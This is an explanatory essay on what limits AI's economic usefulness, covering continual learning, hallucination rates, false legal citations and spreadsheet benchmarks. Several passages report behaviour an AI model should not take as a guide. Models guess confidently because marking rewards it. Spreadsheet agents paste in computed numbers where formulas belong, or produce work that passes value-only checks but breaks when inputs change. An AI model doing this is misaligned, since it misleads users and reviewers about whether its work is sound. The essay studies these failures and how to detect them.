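# Is continual learning what limits AI's economic usefulness, or does a new bottleneck always follow?

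## When one missing ability limits what AI can do

Large language models are programs trained on vast amounts of text to write, reason and use computers. By late 2026 they were proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations, yet few employers could give one a whole job to do unsupervised. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote of OpenAI's GPT-6, "It can solve Millennium Prize problems, but it can't be my video editor." Patel blames the models' weak ability to learn. Others blame different failings of the models, or the time it takes for people to check AI's work and for firms to adopt AI.

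In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of seven unsolved problems. The one about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, was solved in September 2026. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) credits an internal model "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra", the version OpenAI was selling. GPT-6 Astra's role was to write the finished proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee who worked with the company's model Claude, settled the Riemann hypothesis in November, as Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*.

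Still, the contrast holds within a single product. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the model's scores as 98% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 41% on AutomationBench, which OpenAI lists under professional work. The two scores aren't directly comparable, but 41% leaves much of AutomationBench undone. Patel had raised this possibility before the proof, asking the mathematics educator Grant Sanderson on the Dwarkesh Podcast whether AI might solve a Millennium problem and still be unable to automate many human tasks.

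### How a model learns, and when it stops

A model is a network of simple processing units, and the strength of each connection between them is a number called a weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers set the weights in stages. In pre-training, they run billions or trillions of examples through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights a little after each error to reduce it. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and produces a base model that has broad knowledge but is not specialised for any particular job. In post-training, developers adjust the weights further, using worked examples, human preferences and automatic checks to make the model's answers more useful.

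A model normally stops learning once it is in use, because developers leave its weights unchanged. The LessWrong essay *When Memories Get Good* explains that updating the weights during use tends to cause catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses earlier abilities as it trains on something new. Otherwise the updates have to be tiny, because so little of what a model encounters in use makes good training data. Some companies are trying to overcome these problems. The start-up Engram describes its models as "always training", a phrase its founders discuss on Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, though this is the company's own account, given on an investor's podcast.

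A released model does have a context window, which is the text it can take into account at one time, including instructions, documents and its own work so far. The essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares a window of 128,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) to a 300-page book. A model can learn a new pattern from a few examples in its window. This is called in-context learning, and it doesn't change the model's weights, so what the model learned is lost when the session ends unless someone saves the text. Information can also be lost during a long session, because coding tools have usually summarised the work so far when the window fills up. OpenAI concedes that each summary can drop details such as why an attempted fix failed. GPT-6 Astra can keep notes and search its earlier windows instead.

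### Agents and checkable work

An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as files, browsers and code. Software around the model carries out each action it chooses and adds the result to the context window, so the model can use it to choose the next step.

The Navier–Stokes proof came from an unusually large group of about 10,000 AI agents, which worked at the same time and exchanged 2.7 million messages. OpenAI gave the agents a stored copy of the internet and the ability to run code. They finished about 88 hours after the first agents started, and the Lean version took another 17 hours. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) attributes mathematicians' confidence in the result to the Lean check.

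Checkability matters during training too. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on tasks whose results a program can check. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), described it as the major new stage of training to emerge in 2025. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert explains that the model produces several answers to each of many questions. A program scores each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, so nobody has to read the answers. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make answers like the correct ones more likely, and the cycle repeats, sometimes hundreds or thousands of times over the same questions. For example, the program might check that the model's sum of the primes below 20 is 77, or that a function it wrote to compute Fibonacci numbers returns 55 for the tenth.

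It is much harder to write a program that checks whether an interview is well edited than one that checks a proof. That may be part of why models are better at proving theorems than at editing video, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Lambert also reports that the gains carry over to some domains the models never saw in this training.

### Tasks, jobs and useful work

An AI's work is economically useful if someone would pay for it after accounting for the human time spent instructing the AI and checking and correcting its output. If a model saves an hour of drafting but its draft takes an hour and a quarter to correct, it has done no useful work. Difficult work isn't necessarily useful in this sense. For example, a proof can be a historic achievement without helping a firm that needs to close its accounts.

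Tasks also differ from jobs. A task is a bounded piece of work for which someone supplies the materials, says what is wanted, and can recognise when it is done. A job is an ongoing responsibility for a changing set of tasks, including working out which ones need doing.

According to an advertisement on Patel's Dwarkesh Podcast, Google's Gemini Omni can do one editing task, changing the background of an uploaded video. Even if that is true, an editor would still have to decide which twenty minutes of a three-hour conversation to drop, guess what this particular host will object to, track down a missing audio file, and use last week's complaints to improve next week's episode. Ethan Mollick, in One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI*, makes a similar point about consultants and designers, who have to win agreement from the people involved and understand the unwritten rules about what those people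 need.

Even in the Navier–Stokes effort, the agents did a task within a larger job that OpenAI's staff handled. The staff chose the problems. They saw that an early success on the related Euler equations made Navier–Stokes the most promising target, so they moved agents to it. They also used another AI tool to gather the best ideas from each group and pass them on.

A model can do many of the tasks in a job and still fail at the job, and the failure alone does not show which ability is missing.

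### The test for a binding constraint

A binding constraint is the limit that currently holds output down. If improving one thing while holding the rest fixed raises output, that thing is the binding constraint. "Bottleneck" is the everyday word for a binding constraint, although many writers on AI use it for any serious weakness.

Suppose an AI drafts 100 invoices an hour, but a person has to check each one before it goes out and can check only 10 an hour. The firm sends 10 invoices an hour because checking limits its output. Doubling the drafting speed would only add to the backlog, while doubling the checking speed would let the firm send 20 an hour.

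That conclusion applies only to the office as it is now. With ten checkers, the firm sends 100 invoices an hour. An eleventh checker would have nothing to do, and faster drafting alone wouldn't help either, because all ten checkers are fully occupied. Drafting and checking now both limit output, which a test that changes one thing at a time won't reveal. If the firm has only eight customers an hour to bill, output is limited by demand rather than by anything in the office.

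Improving one step can also relieve a queue at another. If the drafts became so accurate that the firm could safely send four in five without a check, one person checking 10 an hour would be enough for 50 invoices an hour. Human checking was the constraint, and a more accurate model would loosen it, though a faster one would not. So "the model is not good enough" and "people are too slow to check it" sometimes describe the same limit.

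Economists have a more exact version. Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005), in *Growth Diagnostics*, wanted to advise governments that cannot carry out every reform at once. They asked how the welfare of the average person, u, responds to a small change in one distortion of the economy, τⱼ, such as a tax:

du/dτⱼ = −λⱼ + Σᵢ λᵢ ∂(μᵢˢ − μᵢᵖ)/∂τⱼ

The multiplier λⱼ is the direct gain from shrinking distortion j slightly. If it is zero, the constraint does not bind. The sum adds up the side effects on other distorted activities. Society values a little more of activity i at μᵢˢ, private firms and households value it at μᵢᵖ, and each gap between the two is weighted by its own multiplier. Side effects can cancel the direct gain or turn it into a loss. In the invoice office, the checker might have to spend time sorting twice as many drafts, and faster drafting would then lower output. Hausmann and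 colleagues thought nobody could work out most of these side effects in advance, so they advised governments to reduce the distortions where the direct gain looks largest.

### Gaps that do not bind

Many of the abilities a system lacks make no difference in a given line of work. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that current AI can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. Its absence didn't limit AI there because someone had already posed the question, but it presumably would matter for a mathematician whose work is to open up a new field.

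An ability can be necessary for a job without being what limits output. An AI has to read a customer's order before it can draft the invoice, but if it already reads every order correctly, better reading adds nothing. An ability is necessary if output falls without it, but it limits output only if improving it makes output rise. People often treat evidence that an ability is necessary as evidence that it limits output. For example, every good employee learns on the job, which suggests that such learning is necessary for holding a job, but this does not show that giving today's models more of it, and changing nothing else, would raise what they produce.

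The largest gap between AI and humans is found by comparing their abilities, not by measuring output, so it may not be what most limits AI's usefulness. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) compared the models of its time with a broad range of human cognitive abilities, scored them near 0% on storing long-term memories, and called this "perhaps the most significant bottleneck". Andrew Lampinen, in Infinite Faculty's *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, reports a growing sense that continual learning is among the areas where humans are furthest ahead. These are good reasons to suspect that memory limits AI in many jobs, but the suspicion still needs to be tested. Hausmann and colleagues warned against a similar mistake in development policy, which is to assume that a country's largest economic distortion is what holds back its growth. Abolishing even a very heavy tax on foreign borrowing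 may do almost nothing for growth if the country lacks demand for investment rather than savings. Similarly, a memory score of zero would matter little in work that starts afresh with every customer.

What limits AI's usefulness depends on the work. In drug development, a better model of chemistry would not speed up clinical trials. One Useful Thing points out that AI could produce ten times as many good drug candidates and still be held up by these trials, which need time to recruit, dose and monitor real patients.

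Mollick's other main case is harder to classify. Researchers used the model GPT-4.1 to reproduce and update 12 Cochrane reviews, which pool the results of many medical studies. They finished in two days work that they estimated would take 12 work-years by traditional methods. The system could not open supplementary files or email authors for unpublished data. Those failings caused less than 1% of the errors, but they meant that a person with expertise had to stay involved. Mollick counts this as a bottleneck and writes that a system is only as functional as its worst components. That is a fair description of full automation but too strong for output, since the reviews were finished far faster despite these failings. How much one weak ability limits the usefulness of the others depends on how the abilities combine, and economists have competing formulas for that.

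Patel's line fits any of several problems that could keep AI from doing the video editor's job, and more than one could occur at once. The model might forget the host's corrections, misjudge the pacing, misuse the editing software, or do everything passably but still need so much review that the host saves no time.

For paid work more generally, any of three gaps in the models' abilities could be the one that limits what AI can do. The first is factual recall, which means stating facts correctly from memory and admitting ignorance when memory fails. The second is writing spreadsheet formulas that recalculate the results when someone changes an input, instead of typing in fixed numbers. The third is continual learning, which means making lasting improvements from experience after deployment without losing earlier abilities. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Patel called its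 absence a "huge huge problem" in 2025, that OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever agreed, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was more hopeful.

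## Getting facts right

A model that answers a factual question from memory relies only on its weights, which contain no list of facts. Pre-training adjusts the weights slightly for each passage, making the words that came next more probable after similar text. Thousands of documents give Einstein's birthday as 14 March, and they all shift the weights in the same direction. A birthday that appears in a single obituary causes only one small shift, which later training on other text can undo.

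When asked for the obscure birthday, the model will usually still give a date. It generates text by assigning a probability to every possible next word, and after "her birthday is" the most probable words are dates, even if the correct one is no more probable than the others. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai's birthday is in the autumn. Researchers call plausible falsehoods like these hallucinations.

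### Why models recall rare facts badly

Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one person's from everyone else's. For facts like these, Kalai and colleagues proved a lower limit on how often a base model (one that has had only pre-training) will be wrong. The limit depends on the singleton rate, the share of such facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

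The idea comes from a method of Alan Turing's for estimating how much a sample has missed. If a fifth of the sightings in a birdwatcher's log are of species that appear there only once, the next sighting has about a one in five chance of being a species that isn't in the log at all. Facts seen once similarly indicate how many facts the training data left out. The full result, which holds with at least 99% probability, is:

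error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here, s is the singleton rate, E is the number of possible wrong answers (364 for a birthday), and N is the number of training examples. With a billion examples, the two middle terms together lower the limit by only about one percentage point. The last term, δ, compares how often the model produces its more confident outputs with how often the training text contains them. Pre-training tends to make δ small.

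*The System Hallucination Scale* (2026) describes a proof by other researchers that every language model will hallucinate on some inputs. Kalai and colleagues reply that a program could avoid hallucinating by using a stored set of answers and a calculator, and saying "I don't know" to everything else. The disagreement seems to depend on whether "I don't know" counts as an error.

### Why guessing pays

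Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know", but the usual way of marking answers discourages it. Suppose the model's best answer has probability p of being right. Right-or-wrong marking gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so the expected scores are:

guess: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

abstain: 0

If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer or no answer earns zero, guessing raises the expected score whenever the probability of being right, p, is above zero, even if the model is picking one date out of 365. If a wrong answer instead loses k points, the expected score from guessing is p − k(1 − p), which is above zero only if p is greater than k/(1 + k). To make guessing worthwhile only above a confidence level t, the examiner sets k = t/(1 − t). A penalty of 1 point makes answering worthwhile only when the model is more than 50% confident. A penalty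 of 3 raises the threshold to 75%, and a penalty of 9 raises it to 90%.

Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". Developers compete on these scores, so they have a reason to prefer models that guess. Scoring during post-training can also encourage guessing. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that some reward models, programs that rate answers during training, favour long and confident ones. RLVR also teaches guessing if its checker gives 0 to both wrong answers and "I don't know", because training then reinforces lucky guesses but never abstaining.

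Models have some of the information they need to decide when not to answer. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's measurements showing that, before reinforcement learning, GPT-4's confidence closely matched its accuracy on multiple-choice questions. They propose that tests state the penalty for a wrong answer in each question, so that a model can adjust how readily it answers.

### What a hallucination rate measures

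OpenAI's SimpleQA (2024) was an early test that separated wrong answers from refusals to answer. People wrote short questions with one right answer, and a grader marked each response correct, incorrect or not attempted. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) is a larger test built for the firm Artificial Analysis, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. An AI agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources, aiming for ones only an expert could answer. The models had no search tools and were instructed to answer only if confident.

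The test's net score subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of correct ones, which amounts to a penalty of 1. Only three of the 36 models in the first round scored above zero. GPT-5 tied for the most correct answers, at 39%, but it answered wrongly on 81% of the remaining questions. That 81% is its hallucination rate, which Jackson and colleagues define as:

incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

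The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't get right. A model that gets 80 of 100 questions right, gets 10 wrong and declines the other 10 has a hallucination rate of 50%, although only 10% of its responses are wrong. A model that gets 40 right, gets 15 wrong and declines 45 has a rate of only 25%, even though it gives more wrong answers.

Recent models differ widely on this measure. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra in November. In October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Artificial Analysis' results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79% of questions correctly and has a net score of 67, so it must answer about 12%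 incorrectly. The same calculation works for the other models, and the table marks figures obtained this way with "about".

| Model | Correct | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | about 57% | about 12% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | 50% | about 17% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | about 4–5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | about 2% |

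GPT-6.2 Astra ranks second to Fable 5.2 for correct answers, so it answered between 12% and 21% of all questions wrong. These shares apply only to hard questions that the models answered without looking anything up. The share of wrong answers is presumably much lower on the everyday questions most people ask.

Which model is best depends on how heavily mistakes are penalized. Fable 5.2 has the highest net score when a wrong answer subtracts as much as a right one adds. With a penalty of 3, Fable 5.2, Carbon and Argon score nearly the same, at 43, about 45 and 42. With a penalty of 9, Argon scores about 30 and Carbon about 20, while Fable 5.2 falls to about −29. This assumes that the models would answer the same questions whatever the penalty, but a model told that the penalty was 9 might guess less.

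Recall has improved quickly. On the original questions, the best share of correct answers rose from 39% in the first round to 67% for Claude Fable 5.1, according to Artificial Analysis, which has since removed questions that had become too easy. Guessing has also fallen. Gemini 3 Pro had a hallucination rate of 88%, according to *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning*. The next version cut that by 38 percentage points, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. Google's Argon guessed even less. On the original questions, it guessed far less than GPT-6 Astra but got 13 percentage points fewer right, so their net scores were almost equal, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026).

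### Looking facts up

A model with a search tool doesn't have to remember a fact. It can look the fact up each time someone asks and answer from the results, which is called retrieval.

Retrieval replaces one hard step with several easier ones, each of which can fail. The model first has to identify when it needs to search, which an overconfident model may not do. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a small model that is good at identifying gaps in its knowledge could suit this kind of work. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered only 16% of their questions correctly, but it had a low hallucination rate of 26%.

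The model also needs enough knowledge to write a sensible query. If a property lawyer asks about "the PSA deadline", meaning a purchase and sale agreement, a model that takes PSA for a medical test will search for the wrong thing. The search may also return a document that is outdated or wrong. Even an accurate quote from a real court ruling will mislead the reader if a higher court has overturned the ruling.

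Finally, the model has to report the source correctly. Models rarely invent anything when summarising a short text they are given. The Day After AI's *Gemini 2.0 Flash Hits 0.7% Hallucination Rate* gives that model's result in October 2025 on a test of this kind run by the company Vectara. AI assistants do much worse when answering questions about the news. The European Broadcasting Union found that they misrepresented news content in 45% of the cases it evaluated, according to Voronoi, a site that publishes charts. The two tests used different systems and different definitions of an error, so search can't explain the whole difference. But the results suggest that how well a model summarises a text it is given is a poor guide to how well it will do when it also has to find the text.

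If the search finds nothing useful, the model must again either guess or say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues say their analysis also covers models with search, because marking that rewards guessing still rewards it when a search fails.

### False citations in court

The harm from false facts is easy to see in law, because lawyers have to cite real cases and the other side has every reason to check them. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that a public tracker had found 1,598 US court cases involving AI-invented citations by June 2026, up from about 200 a year earlier. In one of them, a court ordered sanctions of more than $110,000 against lawyers who had submitted 15 nonexistent cases and eight made-up quotations. According to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*, a New York judge imposed sanctions that ended a case, then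 ordered the lawyer who had filed the false citations to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them.

The count rose about eightfold while models' recall was improving. Both could happen because the number of false citations depends on how many lawyers use AI and how carefully they check its work, as well as on how often the AI is wrong. The people running the tracker may also have become better at finding cases. Still, the figures make it hard to argue that hallucinations kept lawyers from using AI. There seems to be no published study that measures whether better recall or retrieval led them to use it more.

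Many of these lawyers could have caught the errors by looking up the citations. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware case in which a local lawyer explained that the brief had arrived at the last minute. Hallucinations therefore make AI less useful partly because checking for them takes time. Suppose an AI draft with 20 citations saves a lawyer four hours before any checking. If it takes two minutes to confirm that each case exists, checking takes 40 minutes and the draft still saves over three hours. A retrieval system that links to every case would save most of those 40 minutes. But if the lawyer also has to spend 15 minutes reading each case to see whether it supports the argument, the reading takes five hours, which is more than the draft saved. The limit is then how well the model reads cases, and better recall would do little to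 improve that.

Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark, a test of legal work, now accounts for the harm a single false fact can do. In the version Artificial Analysis runs, work that meets every other requirement gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination.

### Where recall limits output

Poor recall was most clearly a bottleneck when people asked models for published facts and the models couldn't look them up. A search tool changes little else about a model, so if adding one improves the answers, missing facts were limiting them. Poor recall matters much less where something else easily catches the mistake. If a coding agent misremembers a function's name, the program fails when the agent runs it, and the agent can correct the name. The Navier–Stokes agents could look up theorems, and Lean would have rejected a proof that relied on a false one.

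The gap still limits a model's usefulness when the fact isn't written down anywhere the model can search, when checking an answer takes about as long as finding it, or when nothing prompts the model to look the fact up. A lawyer who reads a lease and remembers an obscure rule about deposits will check it, but a model that retained nothing about the rule has no reason to search for it.

Reducing guesses only partly solves the problem. Argon gives few wrong answers, but it leaves about half of the questions without a full answer, and a person has to find what's missing. That helps a firm whose staff spend their time hunting for errors, but not one that needs the answers themselves.

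Factual recall doesn't seem to be the main limit in longer office work. When Artificial Analysis tested Gemini 4 Carbon in October, the model had the best net score of any on factual questions. Yet it trailed at least three others on AA-Briefcase, a test in which agents produce spreadsheets, presentations and memos from realistic business files. Models differ in many ways, so a ranking can't isolate the effect of recall. But Carbon's improvement over Argon on AA-Briefcase also suggests that recall isn't the main limit, because the largest gain was in how well Carbon presented its work.

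## Spreadsheet formulas that work

A spreadsheet can display all the right numbers and still be useless to the person who asked for it. Each cell contains either a typed-in value or a formula that calculates a value from other cells. When someone changes an input, the program recalculates every formula that depends on it but leaves typed-in values unchanged. That matters because people usually build a forecast so they can change the assumptions and see what happens.

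Suppose a firm asks an agent to forecast three months of revenue at a price of $20. The agent puts the price in its own cell and writes formulas for January and February that multiply the price by the units sold. For March, it types in 2,400. The sheet looks fine at first, but if someone raises the price to $25, the January and February figures update and March stays at 2,400.

| | Units | Revenue at $20, either way | Revenue at $25, formulas throughout | Revenue at $25, March typed in |
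|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 100 | $2,000 | $2,500 | $2,500 |
| February | 110 | $2,200 | $2,750 | $2,750 |
| March | 120 | $2,400 | $3,000 | $2,400 |
| Total | 330 | $6,600 | $8,250 | $7,650 |

The total is now $600 too low, and no error message appears. The sheet seems to work because the total still changes. If the agent had typed in the total as well, it would have stayed at $6,600, and someone might have noticed.

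A wrong range can stay hidden in the same way. If the sheet has an empty row for April and the total adds up only January to March, the total is correct until someone enters April's sales. A broken reference is easy to spot if someone has deleted a cell that the formula uses, because the formula shows an error message. But a formula that multiplies the price by February's units instead of March's produces a believable number.

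*MBABench* (Yen, Poeltl and colleagues, 2026) documents AI agents making these mistakes. In a trading simulation with more than 1,000 rows, Claude calculated the results outside Excel and pasted them in. In another workbook, it summed a range that was off by one and got the right answer only because the quarterly figures were so similar. Both workbooks would have passed a check of the displayed values.

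Agents may paste in numbers instead of formulas partly because of their tools. Many edit workbooks through openpyxl, a Python library that can write a formula but can't calculate its result. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) points out that the agent therefore can't see whether its formula works. To check, it has to recalculate the file in a program such as Excel or LibreOffice and read the values back. An agent that calculates the answer in Python and pastes it in skips that step.

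### Tests of displayed values

*SpreadsheetBench* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the best-known test of spreadsheet skills, uses 912 real questions from online Excel forums. Most questions have three versions of the file with different data, including awkward cases such as blank cells where there should be zeros. The model wrote a program to solve the problem, and the researchers ran it on each version and compared the resulting values with the correct ones.

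GPT-4o scored 18%, with partial credit for questions where it got only some versions right. Four Excel experts scored 71% on the same measure, or 62% when a question counted only if they got every version right. This human baseline is rough because the experts answered only 50 of the questions, all within a day.

Changing the data catches a solution that fits only one file, but it tests the model's program rather than the workbook the user receives. A program that pasted newly calculated numbers into each version would pass, even if the workbooks contained no formulas.

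Scores have risen quickly. Microsoft's *Building Agent Mode in Excel* (tmobrien, 2025) reported that a new Excel agent scored 57.2% on all 912 questions. By June 2026, the top score on Ma and colleagues' website was 70.48%. *WPS AI Excel Agent tops the SpreadsheetBench leaderboard, surpassing Microsoft and OpenAI* (GMT8 Press, 2026) reported that an agent from the office software WPS reached 73.46% that month, slightly above the human baseline.

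Agents do even better on a verified subset of 400 tasks. *An agent with a spreadsheet engine beats one without* (Sigurðarson, 2026) reports 91.25% for an agent running on Claude Sonnet. GPT for Work's *We participated in SpreadsheetBench and scored 92.5%* counts 11 of its agent's 400 answers as wrong and another 19 as debatable. Both reports come from companies describing their own products, but agents clearly have little room left to improve on this test.

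AI models did worse in other tests in 2025. *The best and worst GenAIs for spreadsheets* (2025), from ICAEW, the accountancy body for England and Wales, describes tests by Simon Thorne, a computer scientist at Cardiff Metropolitan University. Thorne planted errors in a simple profit and loss statement, and even the models that found some missed others. The best models got about two-thirds of all the tasks right, and Microsoft's Copilot came near the bottom. Some of the tasks were mathematics or logic puzzles, so the overall score doesn't measure spreadsheet skill alone.

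One of Thorne's puzzles also shows how a public test can mislead. Models could by then solve the version in his earlier paper, but not one with new names and a new setting. Thorne suspected they had seen the original in training.

*SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026) uses business workbooks with an average of 12 sheets. Claude Opus 4.6, the best AI model in its first round, filled in about 90% of the required cells correctly when completing financial models, but got only 34% of those workbooks completely right. It fully repaired only 12% of the workbooks with planted errors. Developers have released several stronger AI models since then. This test, too, compares calculated values, so a correct pasted number scores the same as a working formula.

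### Tests that inspect the formulas

Two newer tests examine how the workbook produces its numbers. *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave agents three years of a company's accounts and asked them to build a model to value the company. A program checked that the forecast cells contained formulas rather than typed-in numbers. If a workbook failed this check or its balance sheet didn't balance, its score was capped, however good the rest was. One workbook met 96% of the requirements, but its score was capped at 40 out of 100 because its balance sheet didn't balance in any forecast year.

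Claude Fable 5 scored 53.4, the highest of the 24 agents. On the same tasks, finance students averaged 43.2, junior analysts 66.0 and senior analysts 88.3.

*MBABench-2.0* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 agents on building 101 financial models from scratch. The hardest would take an experienced person about 33 hours. Its 129 grading criteria cover ease of reading and reuse as well as accuracy. For example, formulas should contain no typed-in numbers, and the financial model should keep working with extreme but plausible inputs. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra working in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, passed 16% of the tasks.

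One task was to build a daily model of a company's finances over ten years. Only Claude Fable 5.1 answered all 130 questions about the results correctly. But it failed the task because it had typed in the dates and the ten-year span as fixed values, and its financial model broke when key inputs changed substantially. In another task, Grok 4.6 added a cell to warn the user if any of the workbook's checks failed. The cell counted how many checks displayed "FAIL", but a broken check displayed an error code instead, so the cell still showed "OK".

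### Building a place to practise

The companies that train the leading models don't publish how they teach spreadsheet skills. Chi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Spreadsheet-RL*, do describe a complete training environment, meaning a simulated workplace where a model practises tasks and a program scores it. Theirs uses RLVR with a real copy of Excel:

1. **Write the tasks.** Each task has a starting workbook, an instruction, a correct finished workbook and a list of cells to compare. Chi and colleagues used coding agents to build 5,928 tasks from posts on an Excel forum. A laboratory can pay experts to write more realistic ones, but that is slow. Poeltl and colleagues spent about 2,095 hours of people's time on their 101-task test, or about 21 hours per task.
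2. **Copy the workbook.** Every attempt gets its own copy in a separate folder, so many attempts can run at once without overwriting one another's files.
3. **Let the model work.** It can read parts of the workbook, fill in formulas, delete rows, run code and check the results before it finishes.
4. **Recalculate.** Excel opens the edited workbook and works out every formula again.
5. **Compare and reward.** A program compares the listed cells with the correct workbook. The attempt earns 1 if they all match and 0 if any is wrong.
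6. **Adjust the weights.** As in other RLVR, the training algorithm makes the choices in successful attempts more likely. If every attempt at a task fails, it has no success to learn from.

Because of that last problem, a model has to succeed sometimes before this training can help. Chi and colleagues started with a small open model that solved 12.0% of SpreadsheetBench. Better instructions and tools raised this to 19.3% without training, and training then raised it to 23.4%. On a separate set of professional tasks, the score rose from 8.4% to 17.2%. Most of that gain was in finance, and there was none in real estate. A leading laboratory could use a far larger model and many more tasks, so these results are weak evidence of how much such training can achieve.

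For the comparison in step 5, *SheetAlign* (2026) describes a program that judges formula cells only by their recalculated values. Under that rule, the revenue sheet with March typed in would earn the full reward, and training would teach the model to paste in numbers. Chi and colleagues also allow for comparing the formulas.

A laboratory could also change an input in the finished workbook, recalculate and compare again. If it raised the price to $25, the faulty revenue sheet would receive no credit. Another option is to have an AI inspect the workbook. *DUET* (2026) instructs its grader to check both the text of each formula and its result, and to look for damage to cells the agent should have left alone.

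Typed-in numbers are an unusually easy fault to train away because a program can find them. *Spreadsheet Modeling Experiments Using GPTs on Small Problem Statements* (2026) says anyone can switch Excel to show formulas and confirm that a sheet uses them and keeps each input in its own cell. Confirming that the model is accurate is much harder, especially when nobody has modelled the problem before.

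### Why a task has to be replayable

RLVR needs results that a program can check. In June 2026, Patel argued in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that the task also has to be replayable, so that thousands of attempts can start from exactly the same situation. Patel calls this "grindability", and thinks it matters because models learn so little from each attempt during training.

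Spreadsheets are ideal for this kind of training. A thousand agents can start with identical files, so any difference in their results comes from what they did. The training algorithm can then identify the choices that led to success.

A live shopping site is different, even though it is easy to check whether an agent ordered the right item. Amazon would detect a thousand agents going through its checkout and block them. Prices and stock also change, so two agents might make the same choices and get different results.

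A court case can take years to produce a verdict, and nobody can rerun the trial with a different closing argument. If the lawyer wins, it's hard to know whether the argument helped or the evidence would have been enough without it. A business has the same problem, and its customers and competitors also react to what it does. Success may take years to show, and by then the market in which an early decision worked may no longer exist.

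Patel used this idea to explain why AI had improved more slowly at computer use (operating ordinary software and websites) than at coding and mathematics. But Patel also mentioned that pre-training includes much less good visual data than text, and that video quickly fills the context window. Slow progress on computer use is therefore consistent with the theory but doesn't prove it.

Patel agrees that models could build their own practice sites. A model that is good at coding could write a copy of Gmail, Slack or a shopping site, and a thousand agents could then practise on it without bothering anyone. In June, building these copies still took a lot of human work. Patel expected models to get much better at using computers once they could build the copies themselves, and thought the problem might soon be solved. Rebuilding a complex application is also good coding practice. Chi and colleagues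 had already automated a related job by having coding agents build their Excel tasks without help from human experts.

Training an agent in a copy works best when the original is software. A programmer can check the copy by clicking the same buttons on it and the real site and comparing the responses. To simulate a court, the programmer would have to predict how judges and juries respond to arguments, which is much of what the agent is supposed to learn. If those predictions were wrong, the agent would get better at persuading the simulated jury rather than real ones.

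Training may not require replicas for every skill, because practice in one domain can improve performance in another. Patel considers it an open question how much skills transfer this way. A separate question is whether needing so much practice in advance shows that models can't learn on the job.

### What better formulas leave unsolved

Some financial work is hard to train AI to do, even though the spreadsheet file is easy to copy. A program can check whether a formula updates, but not whether revenue will grow by 3% or 5% a year. Comparing the forecast with an expert's isn't a reliable check either, because experts disagree. When Lu and colleagues used one professional's model to grade another's model of the same company, the median score was only 0.33 out of 1. In all 14 comparisons of share price estimates based on the same year's accounts, the estimates differed by more than 10%.

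All 24 agents that Lu and colleagues tested were better at building financial models than at the judgment behind them, with a median gap of 26 points. For senior analysts, the gap was 3.6 points. The researchers then trained an agent on examples of work from similar tasks. Its valuations improved, but the gap remained.

Poeltl and colleagues found a similar pattern in why agents got the wrong numbers. Among the Claude and GPT agents, 85% of the failures came from misreading the instructions or poor professional judgment, and only 13% from errors in building or delivering the model. For example, some agents paid staff a full month's salary every two weeks. Errors in building the model caused 47% of the weaker agents' failures.

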